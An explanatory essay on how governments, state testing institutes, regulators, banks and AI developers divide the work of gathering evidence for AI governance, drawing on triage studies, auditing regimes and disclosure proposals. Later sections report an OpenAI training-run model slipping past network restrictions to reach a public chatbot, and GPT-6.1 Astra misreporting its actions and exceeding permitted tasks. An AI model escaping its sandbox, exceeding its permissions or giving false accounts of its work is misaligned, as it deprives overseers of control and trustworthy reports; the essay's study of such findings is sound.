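# Who gathers the evidence for AI governance: the division of labour between governments and AI developers

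## Background: the evidence that decisions about AI need

Governing artificial intelligence (AI) mostly means deciding whether a system may do a particular job, and under what conditions. Governments, hospitals, banks and the companies that build AI models all make such decisions, and none of them has all the facts. The division of labour in gathering evidence is about which of them should find out what, and how far the others can rely on the findings.

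A hospital that wants to use a large language model for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by how urgently they need care, will first want to know how well the model sorts. Large language models are programs trained on vast amounts of text that answer in ordinary language. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely available models on 39,375 anonymised cases from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. It compared their answers with the urgency levels chosen by the hospital's physicians, using a weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The best model, from DeepSeek, scored 0.467 and the worst, GPT-5 Instant, scored 0.176. The models also erred in different directions when deciding whom to admit. Qwen and DeepSeek made three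 to five times more needless admissions than missed ones, while GPT-5 in its Thinking mode leaned towards sending home patients whom the physicians had admitted.

This large study answers only part of the hospital's question. It judges the models against physicians' decisions, but *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* reports that people also mis-triage, at rates between 14.5% and 33%. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be the physicians' errors, and nobody followed the patients afterwards to check.

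Other parties hold the remaining facts. The developer, the company that trained the model, knows what data went into it and which failures turned up in its own tests. The host, which runs the model on its servers and sells access, has the technical logs and knows when a new version replaces the old one. The host is often the developer and sometimes a cloud company. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and it can see whether nurses check the model's suggestions or just follow them. A sector regulator, the public body that supervises a field such as medicines or finance, can compare many hospitals. A statistics office can survey how widely hospitals use such tools. State testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine the most advanced models for dangerous abilities,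 which matter less for triage than for whether the model should be on sale. Outside evaluators, independent of both the developer and the state, can check a developer's claims if the developer gives them access.

### A chain from model to harm

These facts form a chain from the model to its effects on people. The table illustrates the chain with a second case, the use of an AI model to break into banks.

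| Kind of evidence | What it tells | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do | The model can find an unknown flaw in banking software |
| Safeguards | How well the developer or host prevents misuse | The model refuses most requests for attack code, but rewording gets round some refusals |
| Use | Who uses the model, for what and how much | A few hundred accounts a month ask for help with intrusion |
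| Sectoral preparedness | How well organisations and their regulator could prevent, withstand and recover from harm | Large banks repair a known flaw within days, small ones within months |
| Incidents | What has gone wrong, or nearly did | Attackers used the model to enter one bank's payment system |
| Wider effects | What follows across the economy and society | Customers move deposits, and insurers raise premiums for every bank |

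Missing evidence about any one link can leave the size of the risk unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers try 1,000 times a month to use a model against banks. Safeguards block 95% of the attempts, and the model produces a working attack in half of the remaining 50, which leaves 25. If banks stop 99% of those, one gets through every four months on average, but if they stop only 20%, twenty get through every month. Even if a laboratory measured the model's skill precisely, the estimate would still span a factor of 80, because the share of attacks that banks stop is uncertain.

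Multiplying the links is a simplification, since they affect one another: banks repair flaws faster once they learn what a model can do, and attackers try more often where safeguards are weak. Sometimes one link settles the matter. If a model plainly cannot produce a working attack, nobody needs to know how banks would cope with one. But this shortcut has begun to fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. When a developer cannot rule out a capability, the assessment depends mainly on the later links.

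Little research on medical AI covers those later links. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviews 20 studies, eight of which tested a tool in live or prospective use. When researchers tested tools this way across several sites, the tools performed worse than past records had suggested, although some still reduced deaths among high-risk patients. Tests on stored records, like the one in Thessaloniki, therefore probably overstate how well a tool will perform in use.

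Unlike the earlier links, incidents are outcomes, so an estimate of the risk can be checked against them, but only if somebody counts them. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates of under-triage (rating patients as less urgent than they are) from 2% to 17.2%, and no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to the AI. The lack of reported events is weak evidence of safety because, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care*, few studies of AI triage in general practice monitor a tool after deployment or report incidents systematically. Checking a tool's records after deployment can reveal failures. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* covers a chatbot that a patient foundation ran for people with questions about Parkinson's disease. Experts had tried it out informally for six months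 before launch. When researchers later went through the full record of conversations, they found an explicitly suicidal message that had not triggered the emergency protocol.

### The evidence dilemma

Evidence of this kind takes time to gather, and developers release new models in the meantime. The Thessaloniki study used cases up to July 2025 and appeared in February 2026. By then, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek had each released a successor to the model of theirs that it tested. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to risk.

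The dilemma is most severe when a decision cannot be reversed. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall them. By contrast, a hospital can gather the missing evidence by running a model alongside its physicians for three months while the physicians' decisions stay in force, and can switch the model off if it performs poorly.

Bengio and colleagues describe ten challenges behind the dilemma and sort them into four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. They argue that the first two groups create the dilemma and the other two make it worse, because bad incentives and poor coordination persist even when good evidence exists.

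Even a fully candid developer would face scientific gaps. Developers train a model towards a mathematical goal, such as predicting the next word, that only partly captures what they want from it. They often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Tests before release also predict poorly how a model will behave in use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. In one experiment they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as the models that made fewer errors.

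Market failures arise because much of the harm from AI falls on people who neither built nor bought the system, so the developer does not bear all of it. A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to one that does not, and it is unclear how far existing liability law would make either developer pay for harm. Institutional problems arise partly because the best models improve from month to month, while a major law takes years. In addition, a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underlie products in health care, finance and education. A single fault can therefore spread through several sectors and countries whose regulators each see only their own part.

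### Who knows what the others do not

An information asymmetry means that one party knows facts that another needs and cannot easily obtain. Bengio and colleagues single out two, both of which favour developers. One concerns training data, about which companies usually disclose little. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and the security of the model, but withholding this information can also conceal the use of unlicensed material. Disclosure matters for safety because the data affect what a model can do. Researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, and outsiders cannot judge the result if they do not know what the developer filtered.

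The other asymmetry comes from cost. Training a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Almost nobody can afford to repeat the experiment, as a sceptic can in many sciences. Leading developers also keep internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell, so outsiders may be studying a model that the developer has already surpassed.

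Access to the model alone would not close the gap. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and those who request evidence from them. These include the model and its data, internal documentation, usage logs, and the computing power and software tools needed for thorough analysis. Without the logs, for example, a regulator with a complete copy of a triage model might still not know what responses patients received from it last month.

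Regulators are in a worse position when a developer uses a model only inside the company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator needs facts such as how much computing power the company used in training to establish that a law covers the company, but it can often compel the company to supply those facts only after establishing that the law applies. A duty to register can solve this problem, but only some laws impose one.

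Developers also lack evidence that others hold. A developer rarely learns what happened to a patient its model rated as not urgent. The Thessaloniki comparison was possible because the researchers worked at the hospital and had its records. Regulators hear in confidence about weaknesses at the firms they supervise, and security services know which groups are planning attacks and what those groups still lack. When CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it stressed that specialists from across the US government could take part and that testing could happen in classified settings. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, agreed that the centre brings national security expertise that complements the company's own tests, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

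Governments also withhold what they know. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models and a classified threshold above which the government asks developers for early access. There is a case for this secrecy, since a published test of attack skills could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The White House also completed a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

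### From a 2021 proposal to testing institutes

The idea that governments should collect such evidence themselves is older than the institutes that now do it. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments manage the economy with regular figures such as inflation, but learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. As a result, facial recognition and deepfakes (convincing fake videos) caught governments unprepared, although researchers had been working publicly on the underlying techniques for years.

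Whittlestone and Clark, the latter of whom worked at the developer Anthropic, proposed that governments continuously measure both AI systems already on the market and progress in research. They wanted ongoing audits modelled on one from 2019, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Their suggested pilot projects included counting the AI systems in use in each sector, monitoring harm from AI nationally, and tracking who controls the computing power and talent that progress depends on. They argued that governments could contract out parts of the work but should set its aims and keep the core data, or industry would end up assessing itself. Governments would test systems that any customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to companies'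 internal information.

Governments have gone further than the 2021 proposal in gaining access to AI models, but less far in collecting routine statistics. The United Kingdom set up a taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AISI that November, the same month the United States founded its own institute within NIST. The European Union followed in 2024 with an AI Office that can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. By May 2026 the US institute, now called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, which ordinary customers don't get. The monitoring of harm that the 2021 proposal asked for is still patchy. Bengio and colleagues note that several jurisdictions have new rules on transparency and incident reporting, which are too recent to judge, and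 find that a lack of incident reporting still makes it hard to tell how well current safety practices work.

The new institutions are also fragile. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, though it continued testing internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October, the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A month later, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that the center had no permanent head and was still not publishing. The AP also reported that its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

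Whittlestone and Clark also predicted what would happen if governments did not build this capacity. They expected companies to deploy harmful systems that governments had no tools to deal with, but this prediction is too broad to score. They also expected surprises to lead to hurried rule-making, which fits the spring of 2026 fairly well. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, alarmed governments, banks and utilities, and the executive order with its classified threshold followed within months. Their prediction that private money would fill the gap with measurement that served commercial interests has partly come true. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but the companies can limit what those firms see and, as the Associated Press noted, can choose not to use their evaluations at all.

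## What makes an actor best placed to gather a piece of evidence

Gathering evidence covers four tasks, which different parties can do: producing a fact by running a test or taking a measurement, keeping it in a log or file, sometimes checking it, and judging what it means for the decision at hand.

In April 2026, British and American organisations divided the work of gathering and using evidence about Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) early access, and AISI's researchers found it was the most capable model for cyberattacks they had tested. The Bank of England's risk chief was then due to chair a meeting on what this meant for finance, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. Another party would have needed the same access to check AISI's result.

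Producing a fact takes access and skill, holding it takes security, and checking it takes independence. Judging it takes knowledge of the setting and, if the decision binds other people, authority. These tasks overlap. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpreting a test accurately can require detailed knowledge of how it was built. Mythos took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, but that network had no active defenders or security monitoring (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*). A bank supervisor who saw only the score would probably misjudge it.

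### The argument from proximity

The case for dividing the work is that knowledge relevant to AI is dispersed among many parties and takes effort to move between them. On this argument, whoever is closest to a fact can gather it with the least effort, and so should do so. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning, saying that no planner could collect the local knowledge scattered across an economy.

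The premise that knowledge is dispersed holds up well. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for evidence on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. But only developers could report with authority on where their data came from, what their infrastructure and models cost, and how their content moderators work. Deployers hold another part of the knowledge. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), companies that adopt AI need to test it in their own setting, but rarely get the information they need for this from developers.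 The premise needs one amendment, because no single party is closest to some facts. For example, the number of banks that rely on one model can only be found by adding up many organisations' records.

Some knowledge is much easier to share than other knowledge. Anyone with an account can put a thousand questions to a public model, which may be why outsiders did so well on bias. Sharing a model's weights or its users' conversations is much riskier, and most companies cannot lawfully receive classified data on pathogens. Sharing can also be made easier. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that outsiders could work on a developer's own servers, or through research interfaces that give them more access than customers get. So when information is hard to share, that is a reason to try to make sharing easier as well as a reason to leave the task where it is.

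The party closest to a single fact can gather it most cheaply, but this often doesn't hold for many facts. If 200 banks each test the same model for the same flaw, each is close to the evidence it gathers, but together they pay for the test 200 times. They may also use 200 different methods, which would make the results impossible to compare. AISI is further from any one model than its developer is, but it can compare models. It has tracked their hacking abilities since 2023 with progressively harder tests, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains.

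An actor that can easily gather a piece of evidence may still not do so. Reuel and colleagues found that developers reported little about social impacts, and that their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped win customers or satisfied a legal requirement.

The main objection to relying on the closest party is that it may also gain the most from a favourable answer. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) cites oil companies that researched climate change and the financial auditors in the Enron scandal as insiders who learned a great deal and did not share it. A developer with a model ready for sale is in a similar position.

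I would be a mistake to apply this only to companies.

 

Governments have interests too. While AISI was testing Anthropic's model, British officials were hoping to persuade the company to expand in the United Kingdom, City AM reported. Banks also gain from showing that they would recover quickly from an attack. The objection therefore counts against letting any interested party check or judge its own evidence, but less against letting it produce that evidence, provided that somebody else can inspect the records and repeat the test.

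### Eight criteria

Proximity lumps together several advantages that can come apart. The table separates them and adds others that a distant party may have.

| Criterion | Question to ask | A case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can the actor reach the model, records or people? | Only the host has the logs of what users asked |
| Expertise | Can it design the test and understand the result? | A virologist can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work |
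| Legal power | Can it compel others to answer or take part? | A supervisor can require a bank to undergo a stress test |
| Breadth of view | Can it compare many models, firms or sectors? | A supervisor can notice that forty banks share a supplier |
| Incentive | Does it gain from finding and reporting the truth? | A developer close to a launch gains from a clean result |
| Credibility | Will those who must act on the finding believe it? | Competitors may distrust a test that a rival ran |
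| Security | Can it keep dangerous or private information safe? | A list of a bank's unrepaired flaws would help attackers |
| Cost | How much money and time does it need? | A developer can test a model during training, before anyone else could set up |

An actor's credibility depends on more than its incentives. People may not believe a well-meaning body with a poor record, but they can believe a self-interested company if they can rerun its test. Legal power partly substitutes for access, since a body that can compel disclosure does not need the developer's consent. Outside evaluators mostly lack that power, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that their access and funding be secure whatever they find.

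The criteria also conflict. Tight security reduces the number of people who can check a result, which makes the result harder for everyone else to believe.

### Nine auditing regimes

Other industries faced the same choice long before AI. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, counting tests, inspections and monitoring as audits. Eight were American: aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the European Union's regime for large online platforms. For each, they asked who developed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

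They then rated the conditions in each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors: uncertainty about the risks, potential harm to third parties, public attention, market concentration, the cost of verifying claims, the sensitivity of the information, and the rarity of the skills. They had to use rough stand-ins for most of these, such as salaries for the rarity of skills and the number of news search results for public attention.

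Nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average, at 2.66, followed by aviation (2.43), medical software (2.29) and online platforms (2.0). In those four regimes, public bodies took part in all three stages. Credit ratings averaged 1.5, and company accounts and radio devices each averaged 1.43. In these three, public bodies mainly set the rules, while private parties collected and judged the evidence.

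Stein and colleagues say that they did not measure how effective the audits were or establish a cause, so the pattern shows only what governments do. The ratings are also somewhat circular, because the researchers inferred the cost of verification from how invasive the existing audit rules are, and the sensitivity of information from the government's own classification rules. A state that takes over inspection may well write more invasive rules and classify more of the results, so government inspection could be partly a cause of the high ratings.

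From these cases they drew a three-step logic for deciding who should audit:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, the information is sensitive and claims are costly to verify, independence matters most, and a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work.
2. Ask who can do it efficiently. Where an audit is less critical, and especially where there are many audits to do, the work can go to whoever has the staff, skills and access or can build them.
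3. Match the answers to a type of auditor. Public bodies have mandates and security clearances but adjust their resources slowly. Specialists whom the state appoints have an incentive to do good work so that it appoints them again. Auditors whom the company selects are flexible, but may be lenient for the same reason. Internal auditors know the product best and are the least independent.

The method gives a range of 1.7 to 2.86 for advanced AI, from just above credit ratings to beyond nuclear cybersecurity. The range is wide because people disagree about how dangerous AI is, and comparing industries cannot settle that. Stein and colleagues nevertheless recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests of critical risks that need sensitive information or deep access, such as the ability to examine a model's internal workings. They suggest that private auditors under public supervision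 could handle governance, most security audits and standardised tests that look only at a model's answers.

Public bodies would need far more people for this than some of them have. The paper's estimates, which scale the staff of other regulators to an American AI industry worth $25 billion a year, are 600 to 900 people on the aviation model and 100 to 200 on the medical-device model. The American centre's $10 million budget would pay for about 65 deep-learning engineers at $150,000 each, the lower of the paper's two salary estimates, and leave nothing for computing.

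Governments need not test AI models directly for ever. In aviation, health care and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned enough from continued access to information to standardise their guidelines and, over time, leave more of the auditing to private firms. This is a reason for governments to do their own testing now, even if private evaluators could do some of the work more cheaply.

### Who should write the tests

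Thurnherr and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the comparison of auditing regimes, ask the narrower question of who should develop the tests, regardless of who later runs them. They describe four approaches.

- A state testing institute writes the test itself. This offers independence, security and access to classified information, but it is expensive and does nothing to build up other evaluators.
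- The institute works with contractors. It gains specialist expertise and can still oversee the work, at the price of coordination costs.
- The institute or a developer gives grants to third parties. More groups can then experiment and replicate one another's work, but public bodies have less control over quality.
- The developer writes the test. It has the expertise and can do the job cheaply, but it has a conflict of interest.

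The memo lists eight criteria for choosing among them, though it gives the number as nine. Four concern the risk: the subject expertise required, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and how much it matters that the test's author wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the depth of access to the model, the cost, the technical skill, and how easily a public body could verify that the test works.

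Some of these criteria can override the rest. If serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would give the job to whoever is quickest. They also warn against exaggerating the need for secrecy, since many tests for biological risk only measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the people who write tests for misuse need deep access to the model, because misusers will be able to retrain it. The list does not include legal power or breadth of view as separate criteria. That makes sense for writing a test, which one team can do alone, but both matter when somebody has to collect facts from hundreds of organisations.

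Decision-makers first identify which actors can develop the test, then ask which of them is most suitable. Suitability depends on an actor's speed and independence and, where its interests diverge from the public's, on whether a public body would notice if the test did not work.

The memo gives three examples. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons needs classified information and deep access, so state institutes should write it in-house. An uplift study, which is an experiment on how much a model helps people with a task, could measure how much a model helps people use published biological information. For this study, the memo recommends grants to several third parties, and possibly a requirement that developers write tests that others can verify. It recommends the same for tests of cyber misuse that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The potential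 harm is large in all three cases, but only the bioweapons test is assigned to the state, because of the secrecy and access it requires.

The framework doesn't specify how much weight to give each factor, so two sensible officials could apply it and disagree. The paper acknowledges that the framework is not detailed enough to make every decision. Later events support its warning against letting state institutes become a single point of failure, though. The warning was about budget cuts, but the order that stopped the American centre from publishing in June 2026 had a similar effect on everyone who relied on its assessments.

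### What arrives when a regulator asks everyone

A regulator can also put out an open request for evidence. American agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before making it final. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied what evidence such comments contain. They started with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies. After removing comments shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and supplementary attachments, they had 2,664 left.

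The researchers used a language model to extract citations from the comments. On a hand-labelled sample, the model found about 90% of the sentences containing citations, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites. They then compared types of commenter statistically, controlling for comment length and for differences between organisations and between requests.

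Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did in comments of the same length. Only individuals cited less than businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, and government bodies cited government resources at more than three times the business rate. Civil society groups cited every type of source more than businesses did. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' own rate.

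The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work most, but found no reliable difference between types of commenter. 38 organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own material.

Tran and colleagues go somewhat too far in reading the low figures for businesses as clear evidence that companies act as advocates, relying on status and experience more than on outside evidence. A citation count misses first-hand facts, so a company that reported a failure rate from its own logs, without a link, would score zero. The "business" category also covers every firm that commented, whether or not it develops AI. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their citations or whether regulators acted on them.

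An open request seems useful for gathering published material. Citations mostly lead to such material, and universities and civil society groups are willing to find and organise it for free. Logs, internal test results and customer lists are less likely to arrive this way. A regulator that wants those will usually have to ask the holder directly, and may need the legal power to require them.

### Three questions about banks

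Even when three questions concern the same danger, a different actor can be best placed to gather the evidence for each. The table gives rough judgements of which actor does best on each criterion, using British institutions where possible.

| Criterion | Can a model help break into a bank? | How many banks depend on one model? | How fast could a bank recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Developer | Nobody alone | The bank |
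| Expertise | Developer and AISI | Supervisor | The bank |
| Legal power | In the EU, the AI Office | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Breadth of view | AISI | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Incentive | AISI | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Credibility | AISI | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Security | Developer and AISI | Supervisor | The bank and supervisor |
| Cost | Developer | Supervisor | The bank |

Adding up the rows would be misleading, because credibility cannot make up for a lack of access. It works better to ask first who is capable and then who is suitable, as Thurnherr and colleagues do.

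Both the developer and AISI can investigate the break-in question, as long as the developer grants AISI access. The developer can test earlier and more cheaply, but AISI's results are easier to believe, so it makes sense for the developer to produce the first results and for AISI to repeat the important ones. The tests have to be repeated often. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, a month after AISI's first tests of Mythos, a newer version took over the same simulated network in six of ten attempts instead of three. Neither result shows what would happen at a real bank with people watching the network. To find out, someone has to test the model against a bank's actual defences, with the bank's cooperation.

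A bank supervisor is the natural candidate to answer the dependence question, if its powers reach the banks' suppliers. Suppose that, of 100 banks, 30 buy access to a model directly and 25 more use it without knowing, through one software supplier. The host would see 31 customers on its list, and a survey that asked banks which models they use would find 30. Only someone who asked every bank for its suppliers, and then asked the suppliers which models they use, would find all 55. Banks should already have part of the answer. *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models*, published in May 2026, says that firms should be able to identify and monitor the outside applications and services in their networks.

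The developer has little to offer on recovery. The bank knows its own systems and backups, but it also wants to look well prepared, so the supervisor should set the test and judge the result. British supervisors already work this way. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has said that the Bank of England requires banks to prove their resilience through stress tests and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems (Investment International, *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*). It also plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well firms withstand disruption (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026).

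A supervisor can also learn from many firms what no laboratory test would reveal. When the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms in 2026 how they were using advanced models for cyber defence, they said the benefit depended less on the model than on the tools and controls around it, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*. But the supervisor still depends on the people who test models, because a bank can pass a stress test and still be unprepared if the test assumes an attacker no better than last year's.

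## Evidence on emerging capabilities: developers and state testers

A developer's own staff are nearly always the first to find out what a new model can do, because nobody else has the model for weeks or months. How soon anyone else learns of their findings depends largely on the stage at which the staff made them.

### What a developer learns, and when

Engineers test saved copies of a model during training and watch how it handles its training tasks, and some surprises appear at this stage. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model still in training got through a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had set up the run to stay offline. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI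 made the incident public on 25 September.

Before release, developers look for dangerous abilities, try to break the model's safeguards, and check whether it follows its instructions. Tests for dangerous abilities work best on a copy without safeguards, because a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it. In early September, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without a person guiding each step.

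Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often begins before release. It can reveal things that a short test can't, such as how often the model does things it wasn't authorized to do when nobody checks every action, or how much it speeds up the company's research. Outsiders with access to the model could repeat most capability tests, but they couldn't reproduce the evidence from six months of the company's own work with it.

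Outsiders learn most from system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model and the results. Developers normally publish these on the day of release, which is too late to influence the decision to release the model.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | How outsiders usually find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training | How abilities grow; odd behaviour in training tasks | Only if the developer announces it |
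| Tests before release | Dangerous abilities; strength of safeguards; respect for limits | From the system card, or earlier if they are state testers with access |
| Internal deployment | How much work the model does; how it behaves on long tasks | From figures the company selects, or from a reviewer it invites |

Some of the most useful findings concern models that a developer decided not to sell, and these models may never get a system card.

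### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and to build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The company's own tests then showed more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back, and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe.

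The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The two changes are plausibly connected, because training a model to get past obstacles could also teach it to get past limits. But OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it cancelled the launch.

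Jain spoke to the Wall Street Journal, which made the finding public in an exclusive report on 28 September. Other outlets repeated it within a day. The coverage described which way the model's behaviour had changed, but it gave no failure rates and did not describe a test that anyone could repeat. None of the three press accounts mentions whether a state tester had seen the model.

This was probably enough for OpenAI's customers, since they would never use the model. It was much less useful to another developer that was also training its agents to be persistent, which would want to know what in the training caused the problem and which tests revealed it. If OpenAI had postponed the launch without giving a reason, outsiders might not have known there was a problem to ask about.

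### Who should receive which findings

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early scheme for sharing such findings outside the company. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of the other researchers were also based. Kolt and colleagues took developers' reasons for silence seriously. Rivals could exploit what a developer reports. Reports of failures could damage its reputation and expose it to lawsuits, and a company that reports alone takes on burdens that its competitors avoid. A legal duty to disclose test results might also lead some developers to test less rigorously.

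They propose sending different information to different recipients. The table shows the three categories, with examples from the paper's list for biological risks.

| Category | Examples for biological risks | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Biology papers and datasets used in training; methods for strengthening particular biological abilities | Government |
| Risks and harms | Results of tests on whether the model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen; records of misuse | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
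| Mitigations | Decisions to leave data out of training; identity checks on users who want certain abilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

Developers would receive other companies' reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to join and prevent free-riding. Government recipients would need to keep the information secure, understand it, and have the authority and impartiality to act on it. Kolt and colleagues expected governments to need a good deal of time and talent to meet these requirements.

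Under the scheme, other participating developers would have received OpenAI's test results for GPT-6.1, including the evidence that the model misreported its actions. Details of the training would have gone only to government, although those details might be what another developer most needed to avoid the same problem. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For instance, a technique for making a model behave as intended is both a commercial asset and a safety measure.

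Under the biological list, results from tests of a model's general skill in biology, such as designing experiments, would go only to government, while results from tests of whether it can explain how to synthesise a pandemic pathogen would also go to competitors and outside experts. That makes sense for protecting trade secrets, but it spreads the more dangerous information more widely. Kolt and colleagues recommend strong security for everyone who receives reports, and suggest that developers could limit the most sensitive findings to certain parts of government.

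They describe two ways to put the scheme into practice. In a voluntary version, developers could anonymize reports before sharing them with competitors. Each developer could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. In a regulatory version, the law would protect companies from liability for what they reported and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting.

Parts of this have become practice. In 2024, the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini published some of the information, and leading developers now routinely publish test results with new models. Competitors exchange some of it too. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This comes close to the reciprocity that Kolt and colleagues wanted. Independent experts get inside access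 mostly when a company invites them, and no developer seems to have tried the deposit.

State testers now get the models themselves, which is more than the scheme offered and better than a report about them. But governments have lost ground on reporting. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on very large training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### AI that helps to build AI

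Developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and evidence about this is the hardest for outsiders to get. Outsiders can test whether a model can do research tasks, but only the company can see how much of its research the model does, and it has a strong reason to keep that from competitors. The amount of research done by AI affects the value of all other evidence about capabilities, because test results and safety standards go out of date sooner if AI speeds up its own development.

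Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed its own figures for each, which developers rarely do.

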